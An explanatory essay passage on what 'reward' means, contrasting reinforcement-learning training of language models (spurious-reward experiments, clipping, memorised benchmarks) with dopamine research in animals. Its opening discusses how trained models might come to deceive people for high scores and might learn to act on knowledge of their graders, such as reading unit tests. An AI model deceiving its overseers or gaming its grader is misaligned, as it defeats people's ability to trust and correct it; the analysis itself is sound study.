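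The post compares training to breeding dogs. Someone asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from those that do, kills the rest, and repeats this over generations until the dogs sit on command, although none ever got a biscuit. In the post's words, "Reward is the mechanism by which we select parameters" (the model's weights).

The breeding analogy correctly describes where the number goes, but it describes less well how the model changes. Breeding selects among dogs that already differ, whereas a gradient update edits one network according to how each weight affected the answer it just gave. This is more like a dog learning during its lifetime, if we describe that learning as Skinner did, without assuming that the dog expects anything.

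The distinction matters for arguments about deception. A common argument is that models will learn to fool people to get more reward, because people reward answers they approve of and can be fooled. The post replaces this argument with two separate accounts. In the first, people give high scores to answers they would have rejected if they had known more, and training strengthens whatever produced those answers, without any part of the model needing to want a high score. In the second, training happens to produce a model that pursues an internal goal closely correlated with the score, and the model deceives people because that serves the goal. Deception is possible in both, but the second also requires training to produce a system that pursues goals at all. The post's author once considered it certain that models would play along with training to score well, but came to see it as a possibility.

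The post's example of a learned rule that nobody intended comes from CoinRun, a video game in which researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran to the right. "Go to the coin" and "go right" had scored equally well during training, so it isn't surprising that training could produce either rule.

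A reader of *Models Don't "Get Reward"* objected even to the claim that training favours models with a goal close to the score, saying that this depends on which models are nearby. Each update changes the weights only slightly, so training may be unable to reach a model with a very high score if all the models around it score badly.

A model can know about its grader without receiving the grader's scores, so the post goes too far in saying that a model that doesn't see its reward obviously won't learn the goal of getting more of it. Pretraining text includes research papers, forum posts and code about how developers train and grade models. A model working on a programming task may find the unit tests among its working files and read or run them before submitting anything. Even an ordinary maths prompt can hint at how the answer is graded. The default prompt in the software that Chen and colleagues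 used tells the model to put its final answer in a box, where the grader looks for it. Developers could also give the model its score as an input, as in meta-reinforcement learning, although the common methods don't. A model could therefore learn to act on beliefs about its grader, but experiments are needed to find out whether models do.

### Rewards unrelated to the right answer

If scores work only by changing weights, their effect should depend on what the model already tends to do, as well as on what the grader measures. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested an extreme case by training models on scores that were random or deliberately wrong. The researchers mainly used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights that Alibaba had trained heavily on mathematics. They used GRPO with the same training problems each time and changed only the rule for giving a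 score of 1. They then tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, on which it had scored 49.4 per cent before this training.

| Reward | Which answers scored 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Answers matching the model's most common answer in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Answers matching a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
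| Random | Any answer, with probability 0.5 | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer with something in the final box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss thus produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct scores. Changing the probability of reward from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001 also led to large gains, though at different speeds. With a probability of 0, training had no effect, as expected from the GRPO formula when all answers score the same.

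The effect mostly did not carry over to other model families. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models barely improved when trained with random or incorrect rewards, and some got worse. The effect was also much weaker on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions were newer than the models' training data. On that test, rewards other than ground truth changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and ground-truth rewards did clearly better.

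Even if most of Qwen's answers were right, and random rewards therefore mostly went to right answers, that would not explain the rewards' effect, because GRPO subtracts the mean reward. Right answers would make up most of those with a negative advantage as well as most of those with a positive one, so on average the updates would cancel.

Shao and colleagues found that training with random rewards eventually raised the share of Qwen's answers that included Python code from 65 to 95.6 per cent. The model couldn't run the code, so it wrote down what it predicted the output would be. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, and the others only 28 per cent. The researchers could get much of the benefit without training by making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent. The same opening cut a Llama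 model's score from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent. The training had helped Qwen by strengthening a useful habit that Llama didn't have.

These prompt effects also cast doubt on the starting score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same researchers, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's result on MATH-500 by 19.4 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claim of better reasoning should at least beat what ordinary prompting alone achieves. *Spurious Rewards*, a review by the chip company Graphcore, gives the disputed starting score as 64.3 per cent. With that starting score, random rewards would have added about 6.5 points and correct ones about 14. The comparison is rough because the test conditions differed, but it leaves a much smaller effect to explain.

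Memorization may explain part of the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly in 54.6 per cent of cases, against 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. The problem about 2²⁴ comes from MATH-500. Given a shorter excerpt that ended before the number appears, a related Qwen model completed the question word for word and answered 7. On a newer test, the exact completion rate was zero. Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct scores improved the model steadily, random scores made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and scores that rewarded only wrong answers quickly damaged the model.

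Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorised answers inside the network. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect rewards, it got better at predicting the MATH-500 answers but worse at predicting the full text of the problems and answers. Llama and OLMo got worse at predicting both. By copying internal activity from the trained model into the original one, the researchers traced the recovered answers to layers 18 to 20. Turning certain units in those layers up or down raised or lowered performance on the contaminated tests. This is good evidence that training on spurious rewards can bring out memorised answers in Qwen, though it doesn't explain how a random score selects them.

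In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute that selection to clipping. Clipping lets a token's probability rise from 0.5 to 0.6, but only from 0.01 to 0.012. It therefore allows larger increases for what the model already does often, and the updates no longer quite cancel out. When the researchers removed clipping, the reliable gain disappeared, although some runs still improved by chance.

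Chen and colleagues found nearly the opposite: their runs often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. But one unclipped run collapsed after taking a Llama model, trained on a stronger system's outputs, from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent on MATH-500 within 100 steps. They also calculated that clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than the runs, because a small, consistent bias from clipping could still add up while the ordinary part averages out under random scores. Their explanation is that random scores harm strong models less, because strong models give fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by mistake. In support, they report that the same Llama model also improved on random scores with clipping, whereas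 Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller and weaker model, did not make similar gains. Their argument helps explain why strong models suffer less damage, but not why they improve, since under their own assumptions random scores give correct answers an average advantage of zero.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effect of the model from the effect of the answers it trains on. They took two versions of an OLMo model, one from the end of its general pretraining and one from slightly later, after it had begun training on more specialised data. In 16 paired runs, both versions trained on the same stored answers with the same random scores. On newly generated arithmetic problems, the earlier version gained an average of 0.6 points from its own answers and 2.9 from the later version's. The later version gained 4.5 and 13.7 from the same two sets of answers.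 Answer quality can't explain the later version's larger gains, because both versions learned from the same answers, and memorised test questions can't either, because the problems were new.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, no run got above 23 per cent. The instruction was apparently enough to make the model produce something like mathematical reasoning, which random rewards could then strengthen. But picking the best run requires knowing the right answers, so the modest averages are a better guide to what random rewards do on their own than the best scores are.

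*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, considers the cause still open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Memory probably explains much of the Qwen result on MATH-500, but not the OLMo gains on new problems. The studies share a pattern with Skinner's pigeons, which were fed on a timer and ended up repeating whatever they had happened to be doing. A reward that is independent of behaviour can still change it, in a direction that depends on the learner's existing habits.

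A new reward function is best tested on several model families and compared with random scores, a control that the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends. Even if a new reward raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 20 points, random scores might have raised it just as much.

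## What reward means in animal neuroscience

The researchers who trained Qwen could give rewards by any rule they liked, including a coin toss, but researchers who study an animal have to find out what its rewards are by watching what it does. *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) therefore defines a reward by its effects, as any object, event, situation or activity that can make an animal learn, make the animal approach and choose it, or produce a positive emotion such as pleasure. Rewards have no physical property in common, and no sense organ has receptors for reward as the eye has for light and the tongue has for sugar. The same drop of water is a stronger reward for a thirsty monkey than for one that has just drunk.

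The learning part of the definition is close to Skinner's idea of a reinforcer. For Schultz, whatever leads an animal to "come back for more" reinforces its behaviour, and that is enough to make it a reward. Unlike Skinner, he also counts things that only have the potential to produce these effects, so a meal is still a reward while the animal is too busy to approach it.

Emotion is the hardest part of reward to study, and Schultz writes that "we simply do not know" what animals feel. He thinks pleasure is enough to make something a reward, but that a reward may not need it. Hungry people, for example, eat unpleasant meals, and a laboratory monkey that gets hundreds of 0.1-millilitre drops of water every morning probably doesn't feel a rush of pleasure at each one, though it keeps working for them.

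Psychologists usually call a reward *primary* if it works without training, as sugar does, and *secondary* if it works because it has been paired with another reward. The click of Skinner's toy cricket became a secondary reward once the dog had heard it often enough before food, and the standard human example is money. Schultz instead defines primary rewards as food, drink and whatever an animal needs in order to mate and raise offspring, and calls all other rewards non-primary. By his definition, a food is a primary reward even if the animal had to learn that it was good to eat, which he says is usually the case. Some of his non-primary rewards don't depend on pairing. For example, wild mice that come across a running wheel will run in it repeatedly, although they get nothing for it.

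### What dopamine neurons do when juice arrives

Dopamine is a chemical that some brain cells release to influence others. Many dopamine-releasing cells lie in two small regions of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Their fibres reach the frontal cortex and the *striatum*, a structure deep in the brain that helps animals choose and learn actions. By the 1990s researchers had several reasons to connect these cells with reward. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong dopamine's effects, for instance, and animals learn more slowly to press a bar for food when a drug blocks their dopamine receptors. Schultz and his coworkers recorded from these cells one at a time in awake monkeys to find out what the cells do when a reward arrives.

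In one task, a small light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get fruit juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light appeared, and the neurons now fired their burst after the light and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired more slowly than their resting rate exactly when the juice would have come. Nothing marked that moment, which was more than a second after the light, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of the time.

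*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) proposed that dopamine neurons signal a *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. The neurons fire more when the outcome is better than expected, less when it is worse, and at their usual rate when a reward arrives exactly as predicted. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons responded this way. Puffs of air on the hand and drops of salt water in the mouth did not increase firing, so the neurons were not responding to just any noticeable event. Unfamiliar sights and sounds did increase it, but usually only the first few times.

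The proposal fitted an older finding about learning, called *blocking*. Suppose a rat has learned that a light predicts food. The experimenter then adds a sound, so that the light and sound come on together before the food. Even after many repetitions, the rat learns little or nothing about the sound, because the light already predicts the food and there is no prediction error to learn from.

### The match with temporal-difference learning

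Schultz, Dayan and Montague noticed that the recordings resembled the temporal-difference error, δ, which engineers were already using to train machines. A small calculation shows how close the match is. Suppose the juice is worth 1, later rewards count in full, and V is the value of the juice the monkey predicts when it sees the light. V starts at 0. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the prediction just before it stays at 0. The error is therefore V − 0 at the light and 1 − V at the juice. With a learning rate of 0.5, each trial moves V halfway towards 1.

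| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| After full learning | 1 | 0 |
| After full learning, juice omitted | 1 | −1 |

The two errors add up to 1 on every trial with juice, so the total response stays the same as it shifts from the juice to the light. Blocking follows from the same arithmetic. If the light already predicts 1 and the experimenter adds a sound, the error at the juice is 1 − 1 = 0, so the prediction attached to the sound stays at 0.

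The table leaves out the time between the light and the juice. In the simulation that Schultz and colleagues ran, the juice came 20 steps after the cue, and the error had to move back through the steps in between. They assumed that the brain represents each step separately, but admitted that almost nothing was known about how. The −1 in the last row is also harder to measure than a positive error, because neurons can't fire fewer than zero times a second and so their firing rate can fall less than it can rise. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* recommends measuring how long the dip lasts as well as how deep it is.

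According to this hypothesis, the burst corresponds to the reinforcement signal, not the reward signal R. A drop of juice that the monkey fully expects is still a reward, since the monkey reaches for the lever to get it, but the dopamine neurons barely respond. In the model, another part of the brain must supply these neurons with R, a measure of how good the juice is. Popular accounts that call dopamine "the brain's reward signal" therefore confuse two signals that the hypothesis distinguishes.

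### Switching the neurons on

Recordings can't show whether the bursts cause learning or merely accompany it. Researchers tested this with *optogenetics*, in which they use a gene to make chosen neurons sensitive to light, then switch them on or off through an optical fibre in the brain. A natural burst lasts only about 200 milliseconds. Kim, Baratta and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward*, imitated it with brief pulses of light in mice and found that the pulses were enough to reinforce an action. Other mice learned to press a lever that switched on their own dopamine neurons. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, a review of such work, reports that some kept pressing even when each press also shocked their feet.

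These results show that dopamine bursts can reinforce behaviour, but not that the bursts work as prediction errors, because food would reinforce lever pressing too. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tested this more directly in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, using a procedure called blocking. They taught rats that a sound meant sugar water, then added a light to the sound. Normally the rats would have learned little about the light, because the sound already predicted the sugar water. In one group, the researchers used a laser to activate dopamine neurons for one second as the sugar water arrived, creating an artificial prediction error. Two control groups had the same training. One got the stimulation between trials, and the other consisted of littermates whose neurons did not respond to the laser.

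When the researchers later presented the light alone, the rats with the artificial error spent longer at the sugar port than either control group. The difference was clear on the first test trial but weaker over all three (p = 0.055), perhaps because sugar no longer followed the light and the rats were already unlearning the association. To test whether the stimulation had made the sugar seem better, which would also have produced a surprise, Steinberg and colleagues gave rats two flavours of sugar water that they liked equally and stimulated the neurons while the rats drank one of the flavours. The rats' preference didn't change.

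In another experiment, rats found plain water where they expected sugar. As expected, the control groups visited the port less. In other rats, the researchers stimulated dopamine neurons as the water arrived, and these rats kept visiting. The next day, without stimulation, they still went to the port sooner after the cue than the control rats did, but they no longer spent more time there. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026), briefly silencing the neurons has effects like those of a disappointing outcome.

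Most researchers accept that dopamine bursts can drive learning, but they disagree about what the animal learns from them. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which researchers stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned that one event followed another. If a burst works like δ, it should have added value to the cues that came before it, but those cues gained no value of their own. The rats instead connected them with the particular events that followed, even when those events were other cues with no value. So the bursts may have strengthened the rats' knowledge of what leads to what, which is closer to building a model of the world than to storing a value for each cue.

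### Many neurons and many predictions

The 1997 hypothesis treated all dopamine neurons as carrying the same signal. Dabney and colleagues at DeepMind and Harvard questioned this in 2020, using recordings from mice that received seven different amounts of juice at random. Some neurons fired above their resting rate for nearly any amount, while others did so only for the larger ones. The neurons seemed to differ in how much juice counted as better than expected.

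They explained this with *distributional* reinforcement learning, a method from computer science that predicts the whole range of possible rewards. Suppose a reward of 1 arrives half the time and nothing arrives otherwise. An ordinary prediction settles at the average, 0.5. Now suppose that good surprises move the prediction three times as far as bad surprises of the same size. It will settle at 0.75, where a good surprise (0.25, counted three times) balances a bad one (0.75). If bad surprises count three times as much, it settles at 0.25. A set of such predictions records how spread out the rewards are, which a single average can't do. On this account, neurons still signal reward prediction errors, but different neurons compute them from different predictions. In the mice, the neurons that needed more juice before their firing rose above baseline also tended to respond more strongly to good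 surprises than to bad ones, as the account predicts.

An animal's predictions also depend on its present needs. In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016) let rats fill up on either food or sugar water, then offered them a choice between the two. Dopamine release fell for the reward the rats had just filled up on and returned to its earlier pattern once they were hungry again. The simplest temporal-difference learner would lower its predictions only after new, disappointing experiences with that reward.

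Some dopamine signals appear to be unrelated to how good an outcome is. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly low or high. Dopamine in the lower front part of the striatum followed the reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, at the back, dopamine rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site and hardly responded to whether the mouse got a reward.

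The signal in the tail shrank as the mice learned, even after the researchers allowed for changes in speed and turning, so it did not simply reflect movement. It was smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard the same sound, and it grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise. Greenstreet and colleagues call this an *action prediction error*, the difference between what the animal does and what it was expected to do in that situation. If a mouse turns left after a given sound half the time, a left turn produces an error of 0.5, which falls to 0.05 once the mouse turns left 95 per cent of the time.

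Stimulating dopamine in the tail of the striatum as a mouse made its choice made it more likely to choose the same way on later trials, but doing the same in the lower front part of the striatum did not bias its choices. The effect in the tail is reinforcement without reward, since the animal becomes more likely to repeat an action just because it has done it. Such a signal couldn't teach a mouse the task on its own, because it would strengthen wrong turns as readily as right ones. In the researchers' model, the reward prediction error first makes the right turns more common, and the action prediction error then turns them into a habit.

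Some dopamine signals track errors in predicting events that are neither good nor bad. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another, before either cue was associated with food. Dopamine release tracked errors in predicting these cues, and later tracked errors in predicting reward. The first stage involved no reward, so a reward prediction error would have been zero throughout it. This result is a more serious problem for the 1997 hypothesis than the variety among neurons, because it came from a region where dopamine usually does look like a reward prediction error.

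Schultz no longer describes a single dopamine signal. In *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (2019), he separates the prediction error from an earlier part of the response, which depends on how intense or novel a stimulus is, and from slower changes that accompany movement and motivation. He still regards the prediction error as a distinct signal that drives learning.

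### Looking back from the reward

Jeong and colleagues argued in 2022 that dopamine in the striatum doesn't signal a reward prediction error. In their model, called ANCCR ("adjusted net contingency for causal relations"), dopamine marks an event as one whose causes are worth learning. An animal that gets a reward looks back to find out what came before it. Suppose a bell rings 100 times a day and an animal gets 20 meals, each just after a bell. The chance that a meal follows a bell is only 20 per cent, but the chance that a bell preceded a meal is 100 per cent. To judge whether the bell is a likely cause of the meal, the animal compares that 100 per cent with how often the bell rings anyway.

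In one test, they gave mice sugar water at random times, with no cue, and the dopamine response grew as the mice gained experience. Under the standard account, the response should have been large from the start, because nothing predicted the sugar, and it should not have grown.

In *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, an essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscientist who defends the older account replies that Jeong and colleagues tested only simple versions of temporal-difference learning. The neuroscientist's group had earlier run mice through a virtual corridor towards a reward and teleported them partway. Dopamine rose briefly when the mice jumped towards the reward and fell briefly when they jumped away from it. δ should behave this way because it depends on the change in predicted reward from one moment to the next. Jeong and colleagues say that ANCCR reproduces this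 result, but the neuroscientist ran their code and disagrees. The neuroscientist also argues that ANCCR needs untested extra assumptions to explain why dopamine dips further when no reward follows a cue that signals a 90 per cent chance of reward than when none follows a 10 per cent cue.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) made a direct comparison in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. Mice first learned that water followed odour A 75 per cent of the time. Some then began to get extra water without warning between these trials. Others got the same amount of extra water, but always after a new odour, C. In both groups, water still followed odour A 75 per cent of the time, and half of all rewards now came after odour A. Any measure based only on these two proportions is therefore the same for both groups.

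Mice that got water without warning licked less in response to odour A, and their dopamine response to it fell. Mice that were warned by an extra odour kept licking as before, and their dopamine response to odour A fell much less. Temporal-difference learning can explain this because the prediction error, δ, at the odour depends on what the mouse expected just before it. If odour A is worth 0.75 and the mouse expected nothing, the error is 0.75. If water might come at any moment and the mouse already expected 0.3, the error is only 0.45.

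The simplest temporal-difference model failed too, because it predicted the same response to odour A in every group. A version that kept perfect time between trials wrongly predicted a large fall in both groups. Qian and colleagues got a good fit only after choosing a suitable description of what the mouse believes is happening between trials. A critic could object that a theory with so much freedom will fit almost anything. In reply, Qian and colleagues trained neural networks by temporal-difference learning without giving them such a description, and the networks developed a similar one. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary in the same issue of the journal, presents the results as support for the prediction-error account. The results are strong evidence against ANCCR in this task, though they don't explain the growing response to random sugar.

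### How fast animals learn

The newest challenge comes from some of the researchers who proposed ANCCR. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) played thirsty mice a quarter-second tone and then gave them sugar water. One group had 50 trials a day with 60 seconds between them, and the other had six with 600 seconds between them. If mice learn about the same amount from each pairing of tone and sugar water, the first group should have learned in far less time.

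Both groups took about the same total time to learn, but mice with the short wait needed 94 trials on average before they licked in response to the tone, while mice with the long wait needed 8.8. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 and 3.6 trials, respectively. With waits of 30 and 300 seconds, the mice needed 176 and about 17 trials. Mice that learned to expect a shock showed the same pattern. Over this range, the amount a mouse learned from each reward was proportional to the time since the last one, so removing nine out of ten trials did not slow learning.

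The calculation with the light and the juice used a learning rate of 0.5 to keep the arithmetic easy. The theory doesn't require that rate to be ten times higher when the monkey waits ten times longer. A defender could add such a rule, but only after seeing the result, whereas Burke and colleagues derive it from a model in which each reward prompts the animal to look back over the time since the last one. Their evidence bears more on how fast animals learn than on what a burst signals. The dopamine response to the tone still grew over trials and came before the licking, as the older theory would predict.

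In 2023, Coddington and colleagues had connected dopamine with the speed of learning in a different way. They suggested that mice learn a policy directly, much as REINFORCE does, without first learning to predict reward. In the update rules given earlier, dopamine would then correspond to α, the step size, instead of the error. The mice in their study began untrained and learned that a cue meant water. Those with larger initial dopamine responses to the water later developed different habits of licking and moving from those with smaller responses, but the size of the initial response didn't predict how the dopamine response to the cue would develop. When the researchers stimulated dopamine neurons at natural strength, a model with a variable learning rate fitted the effects better than one that learned values.

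The two readings are hard to separate because the update rule multiplies the learning rate by the error, so a large dopamine burst could represent either. They differ most clearly when dopamine falls. A negative error should reverse the direction of learning, whereas a low learning rate should only slow it down. The experiments in which silencing dopamine neurons had an effect like that of a disappointing outcome therefore favour the error reading, at least for those neurons and tasks. Dopamine could still signal error in some parts of the brain and set the learning rate in others.

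Dudhabhate and Costa describe the basic finding as one of the most replicated in neuroscience, but they think the field is probably moving towards a new theory. They argue that dopamine conforms to simple temporal-difference learning mostly in tasks that such learning can solve. They find studies of learning without any reward the hardest to reconcile with that account. Costa is also the first author of the study of neutral cues, so this assessment isn't impartial, but the basic pattern of burst, shift and dip doesn't depend on how the dispute ends. It is still an open question whether the brain is predicting only reward.

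### Learning, "wanting" and "liking"

These disputes are all about learning, but Schultz's definition also included approach and pleasure. For many years, researchers assumed that all three occurred together and had the same cause in the brain.

The assumption comes largely from an experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner in 1954. They implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats switch on a weak current by pressing a lever. *From Reward to Anhedonia*, a later review, describes rats pressing the lever up to 2,000 times an hour, for hours, until they were exhausted. Rats with such electrodes often chose the current over food or sex. Stimulation had this effect in several brain regions, and *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* describes later findings that blocking dopamine could weaken it. Many people concluded that Olds and Milner had found the brain's pleasure centres,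 and that dopamine was the chemical of pleasure.

Prediction errors could explain why a rat presses a lever 2,000 times an hour, so the pressing doesn't show that the rat enjoys it. Juice stops producing an error once the monkey expects it, but a current that drives dopamine neurons directly could produce the same error every time. If the error stays at 1 and the learning rate is 0.5, the prediction goes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and so on without levelling off. The rat might then press faster and faster without feeling anything pleasant. Some researchers explain drug addiction in a similar way, though Dudhabhate and Costa note that this is much debated.

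The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson found a way to study pleasure separately. A rat licks its lips and rhythmically sticks out its tongue when it tastes sugar, and gapes and shakes its head when it tastes something bitter. Human babies make similar faces. Berridge and Robinson call the process behind the positive reactions "liking". They call the pull that makes an animal approach and work for something "wanting", or *incentive salience*. They use the quotation marks to show that neither process need be conscious.

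Rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in their striatum still react normally to sugar, which suggests that dopamine doesn't produce pleasure. Berridge and Robinson reported this in 1998, after using a toxin that destroyed up to 99 per cent of the dopamine there in the most severely affected rats. These animals wouldn't eat or drink, and would have starved in front of their food if the researchers hadn't fed them through a tube. But when sugar water flowed directly into their mouths, they licked their lips just as normal rats did. After the researchers paired a sweet taste with nausea, the rats gaped in response to it, which showed that they could still learn. The animals had lost "wanting" but had kept "liking" and at least one kind of learning.

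Berridge and others also studied the opposite case, in mice with a mutation that left them with too much dopamine. These mice ran to a sweet reward more quickly and with fewer distractions than normal mice, but they licked their lips no more than normal mice did when they tasted it. In other experiments, a tiny injection of an opioid drug into a spot of about one cubic millimetre in the striatum did increase this licking in rats. Injections elsewhere in the striatum made rats eat more but did not increase their apparent pleasure in the taste.

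It is harder to separate "wanting" from learning, because an animal usually has to learn that a cue predicts something before the cue attracts it. Berridge and Mike Robinson separated the two in 2013. They taught rats to associate the appearance of a metal lever with a squirt of extremely salty water in the mouth, and the rats learned to shrink away from the lever. They then used drugs to make the rats short of salt, which the rats had never been before. The next time the lever appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, before they had tasted salt in their new condition. A prediction based on their experience would have been strongly negative. The rats' need for salt had changed the value of the cue at once, much as a full stomach changed the dopamine response to food in the experiment by Papageorgiou and colleagues.

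Rats' lip-licking at sugar changes with hunger and after a bout of nausea, even though the sugar is the same, which suggests that it isn't just a reflex. But it is only an indirect measure of pleasure and can't show what the rat feels. Schultz mentions "liking" and "wanting" as names for pleasure and desire, but considers incentive salience at odds with the evidence that dopamine drives learning, because incentive salience concerns only approach. The optogenetic experiments show that dopamine can drive learning, which Berridge and Robinson doubted in 1998. They don't show that this is all dopamine does, or explain why rats with almost no dopamine in the striatum still licked their lips at sugar but wouldn't eat.

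The separation may help explain addiction. Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993 that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more sensitive to the drug and to the cues associated with it. The pleasure need not grow, and may fade as the body gets used to the drug. People can then crave the drug more while enjoying it less, and can want it badly even when they expect no pleasure from it.

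## Where the two meanings agree and where they differ

The two senses of reward are closest in their effect on learning. When a thirsty monkey gets juice it didn't expect, or a language model's answer scores above the baseline, whatever led to that result becomes more likely. A result that only matches expectations changes little in either case. But unlike juice, a score is a number in a program, so it isn't obvious which part of the monkey's experience corresponds to it.

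In a note on terminology, Sutton and Barto explain that because the reward R is a number, they think it is less like a piece of food than like a signal inside the brain, such as the activity of neurons that influence learning and decisions. Food can trigger such a signal, but so can a memory, an idea or a hallucination. By the same reasoning, when a language model is trained, the correct answer it writes is the nearest thing to a food pellet, and the score the answer receives corresponds to the brain's response to the pellet.

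Sutton and Barto do liken R to an animal's primary rewards in one respect. R defines an agent's task, and one can similarly describe an animal's problem as getting as much primary reward as possible over its lifetime. Evolution shaped those rewards so that an animal that pursued them would usually also pass on its genes, which Sutton and Barto call "its real problem".

They doubt, however, that any animal's brain contains a single "master" signal like R. They regard R as an abstraction that sums up the effect of many neural signals from many systems that assess how good or bad a sensation or state is. Different kinds of reward involve different brain structures, and dopamine neurons receive input from many parts of the brain. R might correspond to the net effect of all this input on the firing of dopamine neurons. In that case, an experimenter who recorded from one neuron at a time might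 never find it.

The output of the dopamine neurons looks more like a single broadcast. In rats, the fibre of one such neuron makes roughly 500,000 contacts with other cells, which would suit a signal meant for large areas of the brain. But Sutton and Barto accept that groups of dopamine neurons respond differently depending on where they send their signals, and the later findings about the front and tail of the striatum also suggest this.

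| | Reward in animals | Reward in AI training |
|---|---|---|
| What the word usually names | An object or event, such as food | A number |
| What produces the signal | Many systems in the brain | A grader or a short program |
| Where the rule comes from | Evolution, and perhaps learning | Engineers, or a model of people's choices |
| Effect of bodily state | Often large | None, unless engineers add one |
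| When it changes behaviour | Throughout life | Usually in a training phase that ends |
| Good and bad outcomes | Partly separate brain systems | One scale with positive and negative values |

### The agent is only part of the animal

People usually compare a language model to a rat and its score to a food pellet. Barto also warns against the first comparison. In his account, a reinforcement learning agent is only the part of an animal that handles learning from reward, and everything else belongs to the agent's environment, including the rest of the animal's body and much of its brain.

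The environment also contains what Barto calls the critic, which gives the agent its reward signals. (This is different from the critic in actor–critic methods, which learns to predict reward signals.) In an animal, the critic is part of the nervous system. A pat on the head, water when the animal is thirsty, or the recall of a memory may trigger a reward signal, but the signal itself always arises inside the animal. The agent's actions could include releasing a hormone as well as making movements. Barto adds that one animal might contain several such agents, each with its own reward signal.

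On this account, a language model's network corresponds to the parts of a rat's brain that learn from reward, and the grader corresponds to the circuits that register how good a food pellet is. Both are inside the rat's brain, whereas a language model's grader is usually a separate program that developers can replace without changing the model.

Reinforcement learning theory takes the reward signal as given and doesn't explain what generates it. Barto considers this an advantage because it has let engineers apply the same algorithms to very different problems. For anyone studying animals, though, the theory leaves out much of what psychologists call motivation.

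### Hunger, timing and punishment

A 1971 experiment by Mollenauer, which Barto recounts, shows what is missing. Rats learned to run along an alley to get food. Those that trained hungry ran faster than those that trained well fed. A third group trained hungry, but Mollenauer tested them when they were no longer short of food. They immediately ran more slowly, without first having to eat the food on a full stomach and find it disappointing.

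A policy trained with REINFORCE would slow down immediately only if hunger were one of its inputs and it had already learned to use that input. Engineers can arrange this, for example by giving a robot its battery level as an input and making the reward for reaching a charger larger when the battery is low. By contrast, the grader of a maths problem gives a reward of 1 for the thousandth correct answer, the same as for the first.

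Animals don't always adjust so quickly. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, a forum post, describes rats that learned while hungry to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. Until they had drunk the sugar water while thirsty, they behaved as if they didn't know it was especially satisfying in that state. The salt-deprived rats needed no such experience before approaching a lever they had previously shrunk from. A change in bodily state therefore alters some behaviour directly, while other behaviour changes only after the animal has tried the reward in its new state.

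Rewards also change an animal's later needs. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?* (2019), point out that food becomes stored energy and wages become savings, which their owner can use later. The points a program earns in a video game vanish once the algorithm has used them. Laboratory methods can hide this difference. A researcher whose monkey works for juice typically ends the session when the monkey is no longer thirsty, so the recordings come mostly from the period when juice behaves like a fixed reward.

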